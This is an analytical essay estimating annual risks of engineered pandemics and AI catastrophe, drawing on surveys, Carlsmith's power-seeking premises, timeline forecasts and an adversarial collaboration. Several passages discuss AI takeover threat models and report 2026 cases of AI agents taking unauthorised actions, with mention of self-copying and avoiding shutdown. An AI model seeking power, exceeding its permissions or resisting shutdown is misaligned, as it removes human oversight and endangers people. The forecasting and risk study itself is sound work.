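Because the uncertainty is so large, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) compares estimates from three methods. The first uses the 2008 conference survey, in which the median chance of extinction was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The median chance of an engineered pandemic that killed at least a billion people was 10%, as Gregory Lewis reports in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Dividing one median by the other is a rough method, but it suggests that respondents thought about one in five such pandemics would end in extinction. The same calculation for natural pandemics gives one in a hundred.

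Their second model starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that a laboratory accident in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

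The third model is a power law. For terrorism, the assumptions are one attack a year, an exponent of 0.5, and extinction following a tenth of the attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. The annual chance of an attack that large is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 0.0014%. For war, the assumptions are one new war every two years and an exponent of 0.41, with biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and a tenth of those ending in extinction.

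The survey's annual figures in this table come from applying the constant-rate formula to the 92 years from 2008 to 2100. The other annual figures are Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own.

| Model | Annual risk | Risk over the longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: engineered pandemic | 1 in 4,600 | 2% by 2100 |
| Survey: natural pandemic | 1 in 184,000 | 0.05% by 2100 |
| Research on pandemic pathogens | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% a century |
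| Power law: terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | 0.014% a century |
| Power law: war | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% a century |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. It is also the only one based entirely on opinion. It comes from an informal survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call subjective and unreliable.

The terrorism model's agreement with the expert panels is probably luck. At a threshold of 100,000 deaths, the model gives 0.32% a year, almost exactly what the panels estimated years later for human-caused epidemics. But its formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, while its count of one attack a year includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in one of the model's main sources, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. If the model counted only deadly attacks, its estimates would fall about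 fortyfold.

There are also reasons to think the models' estimates are too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider new technology the main source of future risk, and models fitted to historical data leave it out. They add that when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about the method usually raises the overall estimate. Suppose someone accepts the war model's 1 in 2 million a year but sees a 1% chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000. That 1% alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, twice the model's own figure. The argument is sound, but its result depends on whether 1 in 10,000 is a believable alternative, and settling that requires an account of how extinction could happen.

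### The case for extinction, step by step

An engineered pandemic could cause human extinction only if a pathogen capable of it can exist, someone is able to make it, someone releases it, defences fail, and no group large enough to continue the species survives. In his critical review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor estimates the probabilities in a similar chain for the next century. He assigns 1% to the existence of a suitable pathogen, 10% to its becoming feasible to make, 20% to somebody producing and releasing it, and 10% each to the failure of public policy and of medicine. Multiplying these gives 0.0002%, the figure in Aird's database. Such products are very sensitive to their inputs. If each of the five probabilities were three times as high, the result would be 243 times as high, or about 0.05%.

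Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that a pathogen that could cause human extinction is possible because each of the necessary properties exists in nature. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. No known disease combines such properties, but evolution selects pathogens for spreading rather than for killing as many people as possible, so a designer might be able to combine them. Fodor replies that the properties trade off against each other. A disease that kills nearly everyone is likely to make people ill quickly, which makes it easier to isolate them. He cites a 2012 experiment in which a dangerous bird influenza became able to spread through the air between ferrets but killed none of the ferrets that caught it that way.

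The most concrete answer to Fodor is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses right-handed DNA and proteins made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes a December 2024 warning by 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. Some of the scientists had been working towards making such bacteria. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that the warning is specific to bacteria that feed on their surroundings and doesn't cover mirror viruses, which couldn't use the cells of ordinary life to reproduce.

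If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria would avoid much of Fodor's trade-off. A pathogen that depends on its hosts tends to run out of them, but mirror bacteria could persist in soil and dust. Steinhardt cites biologists who found that diseases are more likely to wipe out a species if they survive long outside the body or can infect several species, and mirror bacteria might do both. Fodor wrote in 2020 and the philosopher David Thorstad, another sceptic, in 2023, so neither was responding to this case. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the claims about immunity and predators are predictions. 80,000 Hours says making one might become possible within a decade.

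The sceptics' objections are stronger on whether anyone could make such a pathogen. Fodor argues that a designer would need to understand biology far better than anyone now does, and would have to test the pathogen on large numbers of people in different climates without the authorities noticing. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, points to the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height but, according to an expert he quotes, never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A commenter replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. That is true, and it also means that today's evidence cannot settle the matter. Fodor's point about testing applies less to mirror bacteria, because their danger would come from what they are made of rather than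 from a careful balance of properties.

Thorstad also disputes whether anyone would want to release such a pathogen. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, but Thorstad says it had no such aim. Fodor adds that an extinction-level pathogen would make a poor deterrent, since a state could prove it had one only by revealing enough for others to prepare defences.

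In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie, who now works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, agrees that states would rarely release such a weapon on purpose, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidents and unauthorised releases. But he thinks most of the danger comes from non-state attackers. He believes many people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology is difficult. The practitioners Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also say that biological weapons are hard to make. If difficulty has prevented attacks, the risk will grow as the technology spreads, but it will grow much less if attacks have been rare because few people want to carry them out. The number of skilled biologists has grown without a visible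 rise in attacks, which favours the explanation that few people want to attack, but those biologists still couldn't have made anything capable of ending the species.

Fodor observes that far more people work on curing disease than on causing it, and that a successful response in a single country would probably be enough to prevent extinction. Thorstad cites the measures in Wuhan and surrounding Hubei province, which may have reduced Covid cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. However, a malicious designer could choose a pathogen that defeats the available drugs and vaccines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore assumed that stronger health systems would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary biological attacks but remove only 1% of the existential risk.

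Snyder-Beattie has since become more optimistic about defences. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he argues that preparing a medicine for each possible pathogen is hopeless, but that masks and air filters can block a pathogen whatever its design, because it has to enter the body to infect someone. He used to think that surviving mirror bacteria might require something like spacesuits and airlocks, but now thinks that existing respirators and good filtration could protect a household. Enough households and essential workers might not have them in time, and 80,000 Hours reports that many countries have too little protective equipment in stock.

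Killing the last survivors is the hardest step from a large epidemic to literal extinction. Fodor assumes that humanity could recover from as few as 7,000 people, and calculates that a pathogen would therefore have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or through its consequences. No past epidemic came close to this worldwide. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population to diseases that left most of the world's people alive. Fodor also doubts that famine would kill the survivors, since fewer people would share the stored food.

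Proponents can answer that an existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. Snyder-Beattie has moved closer to the sceptics on direct extinction, and now believes that biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly, "even in exotic cases". He thinks most of the existential risk is indirect. For example, a virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use biological weapons to try to seize power. But the claim that a collapse would be permanent needs a separate argument. Thorstad complains that Ord gives none in his discussion of natural pandemics, and *The Precipice* itself stresses how well societies recovered from the great plagues. Lewis guesses that a biological disaster begins to threaten civilisation when it kills about 10% of humanity, but he warns that such guesses are highly controversial.

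Thorstad says most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. His evidence in this part of his series comes mainly from papers on synthetic biology and amateur science, not from asking experts for probabilities. Still, Lewis, who thinks the risk is serious, also has the impression that many experts doubt it.

### Evidence that researchers withhold

Part of the case for a high risk is secret. Snyder-Beattie writes that he knows of numerous occasions when an assumption about how dangerous a pathogen could be, or how well medicine would work against it, turned out to be wrong, but that he "won't describe" them publicly. He has good reason, since a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe could help somebody to do it. But Thorstad also has a fair complaint that he has had difficulty getting people who believe in the risk to tell him what the threat is supposed to be.

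Outsiders cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one if its holders keep it secret. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post urging more people to work on biological risks from AI, concedes that the case for existential risk is not very compelling and suggests that secrecy may be the reason. But if secrecy could replace evidence, nobody could ever show that an estimate was too high. The judgement of people who have seen the details is still some evidence, but most of them chose this work because they already thought the risk was serious, and few critics are in a position to correct them. Outsiders should therefore be less confident in both high and low estimates, and should not treat a hidden argument as though they had checked it.

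Some of the evidence can be made public. Critics of mirror life published a detailed technical report to persuade other scientists not to build mirror bacteria, and outsiders can now examine and dispute the report's biological claims.

### 80,000 Hours' range as an annual risk

80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers, reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as high as 1 in 100. At a constant annual risk, those figures become:

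| Risk over 100 years | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

These figures are 3,000 times and 30 times smaller than the 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. If every route to extinction begins with a human-caused epidemic of that size, and the risk stays at 0.3% a year all century, then between one in 3,000 and one in 30 of those epidemics would have to end in extinction. For the share to be as high as one in 30, a substantial fraction of the epidemics would have to be of a very dangerous kind.

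A note to the same profile lists two estimates outside the range, Fodor's 0.0002% below it and Ord's 3% above it. The ends of the range are close to the medians that superforecasters and biorisk experts gave for engineered pathogens in the 2022 tournament, so it largely reflects their disagreement. A constant rate also poorly describes a danger that depends on future technology. Mirror bacteria, for example, add nothing to this year's risk of extinction because nobody can make them yet. If most of the risk comes from inventions like that, today's annual risk is below the century's average.

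## The annual risk of an AI catastrophe

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe by any of the usual definitions, so researchers have no past cases to count. They have to derive an annual figure from an AI timeline and a conditional risk. Informed people disagree so widely on both that multiplying their estimates gives a risk for 2027 anywhere from about 0.002% to 39%.

### Combining an arrival date with a conditional risk

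Write *a(t)* for the chance that advanced AI arrives in year *t*, *c(t)* for the conditional risk if it arrives in that year, and *S(t)* for the chance that no AI catastrophe has happened before then. If disaster follows arrival immediately, the annual risk is

h(t) = a(t) × c(t) / S(t)

Suppose advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2035 and would then carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe has already happened by 2035, dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives an annual risk of 1.1%. This division changes the result little while the accumulated risk is small, but doubles it when the accumulated risk reaches 50%.

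There would be some delay between arrival and harm, depending on the harm in question. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date when a company builds a system with certain abilities from the dates when that system changes the physical world, when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everybody is dead. The last date is the one needed to count deaths, but anyone trying to prevent the disaster needs the point of no return, which could come much earlier and might pass unnoticed.

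To include the delay, let *L(k)* be the share of catastrophes that happen *k* years after arrival. The risk in a given year then adds up contributions from that year's possible arrival and all earlier ones:

h(t) = [a(t) × c(t) × L(0) + a(t−1) × c(t−1) × L(1) + …] / S(t)

Nobody has data on the delay *L*. Most published calculations implicitly set it to zero, which shifts the risk to earlier years, so the near-term estimate may be higher than the forecaster believes.

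### Eli Lifland's forecast from 2022

Few people have published both halves of the calculation. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who now works at the AI Futures Project, did so in 2022. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, and divided the remaining 50% among three ways things could go well. He gave 10% to a world where alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be fairly easy, 20% to success mostly through hard technical work, and 20% to technical work with a lot of help from governments and agreements to slow down.

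Lifland thought a later arrival would help somewhat, mainly by giving technical researchers more time, so his conditional risk falls from 65% to 45% as the arrival date gets later. The first three columns below are his, and the others are calculated from them.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points | – |
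| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points | 0.96 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points | 1.54 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points | 0.63 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points | – |

The contributions add up to 50.45%. The last column is in percentage points because it divides up the total risk as seen from 2022. Annual risk as defined here excludes cases in which the catastrophe has already happened. If we remove those cases and assume a constant rate within each period, the annual risk is 0.99% for 2025 to 2030, 1.76% for the 2030s and 0.86% for 2040 to 2060.

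People living in 2040 would also know whether AGI had arrived, which would change their estimate of the risk more than the correction just made. If it hadn't arrived, Lifland's figures imply a 40% chance that it would in the next twenty years (25 of the remaining 63 percentage points), and a risk of about one percentage point a year. If it had arrived and proved safe, the formula would give no further risk. The 0.63 points in the table are an average over both situations.

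The risk by a given year also depends on the delay between AGI's arrival and a catastrophe. With no delay, the risk by 2030 is 5.45% on Lifland's numbers. If catastrophe always came five years after arrival, only arrivals before 2025 would count, and the risk by 2030 would be 0.65%. The eventual total would stay at 50.45%. Lifland didn't think arrival and catastrophe had to coincide. He told a reader who asked that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak.

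AGI did not arrive before 2025, but this hardly affects the total because Lifland had given that only a 1% chance. He now thinks his 8% estimate for 2025 to 2030 was much further off.

### Two timelines from 2026

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a much higher probability of advanced AI arriving within a much shorter period. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, defined as a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI", better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The second system matches advanced AI as the term is used here. If Lifland's conditional risk for an arrival before 2030 is still 60%, the forecast implies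 21 to 39 percentage points of risk, nearly all of it in 2027.

Their largest piece of evidence was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% that AI would cause a speed-up that large by November.

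They then extrapolated several trends. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the summer or autumn of 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date if those runs must also show a slower speed-up in May 2026. Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data about itself, so an error in either would affect several of these similar dates at once.

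According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company then redacted the key evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. The magazine also reports that most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not within months. Zvi thinks timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others are treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

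The group's recent forecasts have also moved in both directions, which suggests caution about any single edition. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moving from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a less capable system than the one in his earlier forecast, but an AI company would value it more than all its human software engineers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) finds that forecasters generally moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025 and closer again in early 2026.

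In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published Brendan Halstead's estimate of a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A system that can do all white-collar work would presumably come later, so Lifland's conditional estimate would have given at most about 11 percentage points of risk a year up to 2030. The group's implied risk for the next year therefore at least doubled in three months, and possibly rose much more.

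For a long timeline, the best recent source is the panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

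Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The table combines both timelines with Lifland's conditional risk estimates from 2022, but no forecaster proposed the resulting figures.

| Timeline | Period | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | To the end of 2027 | 35% to 65% | 60% | 21 to 39 points, over roughly one year |
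| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2027 to 2039 | 20% | 55% to 60% | 0.9 points |
| Same panel | 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 50% | 0.9 points |
| Same panel | 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 45% to 50% | 0.6 points |
| Same panel | 2066 to 2099 | 20% | 45% | 0.3 points |

The risk in 2027 alone is 23 to 42 times as high on the short timeline as on the long one, although the assumed danger of advanced AI is the same. The total risk to 2100 differs far less, at about 40% on the long timeline and at most 60% on the short one.

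Different definitions explain little of the gap. If anything, Lifland and colleagues require greater ability, since a system must beat the top experts, while the panel's question only requires it to beat a strong professional. However, the panel's question also requires a commercial release, the agreement of other panellists and a limit on cost, all of which could delay the date.

The two forecasts also differ in that Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel's question has no such condition. An unconditional probability based on the short timeline has to allow for a slowdown. A 30% chance of one that pushes arrival past 2027 would reduce the 21 to 39 points to roughly 15 to 27.

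Some evidence suggests that the long timeline is too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, though experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. The institute's own survey shows the same tendency. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR had measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

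However, a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress on software tasks and still be right that AI will take decades to match professionals in *every* desk-based occupation. Most forecasters who disagree with the panel expect AI to speed up its own development, and the strongest evidence on that point is the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted. It seems reasonable to put substantial probability on arrival within a few years, well above what the panel's median implies, without adopting the November forecast unchanged.

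### How dangerous arrival would be

Lifland's conditional risks of 45% to 65% are higher than most published estimates. The best-known lower estimate built from explicit steps is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021. Carlsmith considered AI systems that are very good at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. He estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the previous ones were true.

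| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% | 14% |
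| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises are mostly about whether advanced AI arrives. The probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%, which was his original estimate of the risk if it does arrive. That is about a fifth of Lifland's estimate.

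The table makes it easy to see which premise somebody disagrees with and how much that changes the total. For example, raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the total. But a long chain can mislead, because people who are unsure tend to give middling probabilities, and multiplying six of those always gives a small number. The chain also describes only one route to disaster, so it leaves out misuse and accidents.

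The premises also have common causes. Intense competition between companies would make people more likely to build the systems and to deploy them before they are safe. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because he estimates each probability as if the earlier premises were true. In practice that condition is easy to forget, and anyone who estimates each step separately will tend to get the product wrong.

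In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to avoid chains of argument by using historical comparisons. He asked how often a newly dominant species has driven others extinct, how often inventions that looked threatening proved catastrophic, and how often ordinary products have serious defects. His estimates of the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on how he combined these comparisons, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

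His average for AGI taking control of the resources people now hold was much higher, at 16% to 26%, so the estimate again depends on the choice of threshold. He acknowledges that most of the comparisons are loose. The estimate from past inventions, like the one for biological attacks, is based on a record of zero events.

#### An adversarial collaboration

The largest disagreement is between groups that have studied each other's arguments at length. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, which is narrower than the usual definition.

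At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Much of this small change had other causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

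Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The institute calculated that learning the answer to the best question for bringing the two sides together would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

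Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its figure gives a rough risk, if such AI arrives, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost all of the gap between their risk estimates therefore comes from what they expect to happen after it arrives.

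Part of the disagreement is about timing. When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were close together on the risk, over the next thousand years, of a wider set of very bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The concerned group put that risk at 40%, most of it before 2100, while the sceptics put it at 30%, spread over the whole millennium.

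The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

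Multiplying these conditional risks by the chance of advanced AI arriving in a given year under each of the two timelines gives a wide range of risk for a single year. Under the long timeline, advanced AI has about a 1.5% chance of arriving in 2027. The calculations ignore the delay between arrival and harm, which makes the sceptics' row in particular too high for 2027.

| Source of the conditional risk | Conditional risk | Risk in 2027, short timeline | Risk in 2027, long timeline |
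|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | 60% | 21% to 39% | 0.9% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | 23% | 8% to 15% | 0.35% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 10% | 3.5% to 6.4% | 0.15% |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | 0.13% | 0.05% to 0.09% | 0.002% |

The rows cover slightly different events, and all four conditional risks predate 2025. The people in the table also need not accept any of these combinations, because their views about timing and danger may be connected. Lifland and colleagues now say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they may well think an arrival in 2027 would be more dangerous than a typical arrival. The sceptics might answer that AI arriving that soon would still need people for many physical tasks.

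### Averaging estimates that differ widely

Averaging the estimates in the table can give answers that differ severalfold, depending on the type of average. The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" started a public dispute over this choice. It collected many people's probabilities for the steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, then repeatedly drew one answer for each step and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible risks. A third of the results were below 1% and about 8% were above 35%.

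The essay's headline figure for the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI was 1.6%. This was the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n probabilities, and converting the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same distribution was 9.65%, about six times as high.

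A critic objected that the geometric mean gives the wrong answer when the probabilities describe different possible worlds. Suppose a coin has either a 1% or a 49% chance of landing heads, and we have no idea which. Over many such coins, a quarter of the tosses would come up heads, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that pays $80 for heads and costs $20 for tails gains $5 on average at 25%, so it is worth taking. Anyone who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

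The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's forecasts of the same event. It gives equal weight to someone who says 1 in 1,000 and someone who says 999 in 1,000, and some statistical evidence favours it for that purpose. The essay argued that the simulated results still resembled forecasts in some ways, so either average was defensible, and that the full distribution mattered more than any summary of it.

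For an annual risk, the critic has the better argument, because we multiply the conditional risk by the chance of arrival and then add up the results, and only the arithmetic mean gives the right total. So the essay's data support a risk closer to 9.65% than to 1.6%. The critic proposed pooling different people's answers to each step with the geometric mean, working out the distribution of the final risk, and taking the arithmetic mean of that distribution.

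Drawing each step separately can also understate both the spread and the arithmetic mean, because real forecasters tend to be worried or relaxed about all the steps. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 25%, because it sometimes pairs one person's 90% for one step with the other's 10% for the next.

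The arithmetic mean also has a weakness, because a few very high answers can dominate it. The average of the sceptics' 0.13% and the concerned group's 23% is about 12%, and would be almost the same if the sceptics had said zero. Using the average therefore mostly means deciding how much weight to give the concerned group. No formula can determine that weight, given how little the two groups learned from each other in eight weeks.

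### Whether the danger ends after arrival

A single conditional risk suggests that humanity faces the danger only once. That would be a fair description if alignment, once solved, stays solved. The annual risk would then rise around the time of arrival and fall to nearly zero once researchers had a method that also works for more capable systems. If alignment turns out to be easy, the danger comes only from systems built before anyone finds the easy method.

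The risk would be different if each much stronger system raised new problems. A company could handle the first system safely and still fail with a later one, because a method that works on one generation might fail on the next. Even well-behaved AI systems might build successors that don't share their goals, especially if competition leaves them little time to check. Zvi describes a related worry, that automated researchers may produce systems whose goals drift further from what people intended with each cycle of development.

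Suppose that in one world AI poses only a transition risk, with a 10% risk of catastrophe over the ten years after it arrives and none afterwards. In another world it poses a state risk, because a new generation of AI appears every two years and each carries a 2% risk. After ten years the cumulative risk is nearly equal, at 10% in the first world and 9.6% in the second. After fifty years it is still 10% in the first world but has risen to 40% in the second.

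The total risk of an AI catastrophe can stay well below 100% even if every new generation of systems adds some risk. If the first generation carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 10%, however many generations follow. The long-run risk depends on whether safety methods improve faster than new systems create new problems. Nobody knows whether they will, and today's systems provide only weak evidence.

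A conditional risk therefore needs a stated period. Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for the first ten years after arrival, for the first fifty, and for the invention as a whole. Most forecasters give one number without saying what period it covers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would look complacent to someone who read only their figure for 2100, but their figure for the next thousand years is high enough to make them look fairly worried.

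### What incidents with AI agents can show

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took actions that nobody had authorised. These cases are the closest thing to a record of past events from which a rate could be derived. They show that such behaviour happens in real systems, and repeated disclosures within a year suggest that it isn't extremely rare.

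Outsiders can't calculate how often incidents occur relative to the opportunities for them, because they don't know how many agents were running, for how long, or with what permissions. They also see only the incidents that companies notice and choose to publish, so a rise in disclosures could reflect worse behaviour, better monitoring, greater openness or more use. Many agents may take part in one incident because they share a flaw, and counting each agent separately would exaggerate the evidence.

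Even if researchers knew the rate of AI incidents, they would still need to know what share end in catastrophe. Suppose they had records of 100 independent incidents, none of them catastrophic. The rule of three, which gave an upper bound for biological attacks, would put an upper bound of about 3% on that share, but the true share could be 1% or one in a billion. With only five incidents, the upper bound at the same confidence level would be 45%.

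Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones, as researchers have tried to do with epidemics, is also unreliable for AI, because each new generation can do things the last one couldn't, and the danger that most worries people comes from systems capable enough to resist correction. Freitas-Groff tried extrapolating from critical AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people and got an average of about 0.07%, but called the method "tenuous and poor fit".

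The incidents can still inform the conditional risk. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns whether misaligned systems would seek power in harmful ways. A record of agents exceeding their permissions is relevant to that premise, though exceeding permissions is much milder than seeking power over people. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics said theoretical arguments rarely changed their views but real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. One of the strongest questions the Forecasting Research Institute found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

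Even so, people might change their minds only modestly. The institute illustrates the effect of an unusually informative question with a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the sign appears and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

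## Why the ranking depends on the period counted

On the evidence so far, a human-caused epidemic is about as likely next year as the year after, while the annual risk of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. The ranking of the two risks can therefore change with the period counted.

### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as a condition lasts, from "step risks", which come from moving into a new condition. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*.

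Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody learns to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A transition risk starts when the change starts, and a change that takes twice as long need not be twice as dangerous. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that there is always some reason to reduce a state risk soon, because every extra year of exposure adds to the danger. Slowing down a transition could make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the case. Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, contrasted risks to meet as fast as possible with risks to manage as sustainably as possible.

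Few real dangers are purely state risks or purely transition risks. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left a lasting danger that rises and falls with relations between the great powers. AI would also leave a lasting danger if each new generation of systems brought new problems. Engineered pandemics are closer to a state risk, because the laboratories and skills already exist, but the level of risk changes as the technology spreads. An invention such as mirror bacteria would raise the risk all at once.

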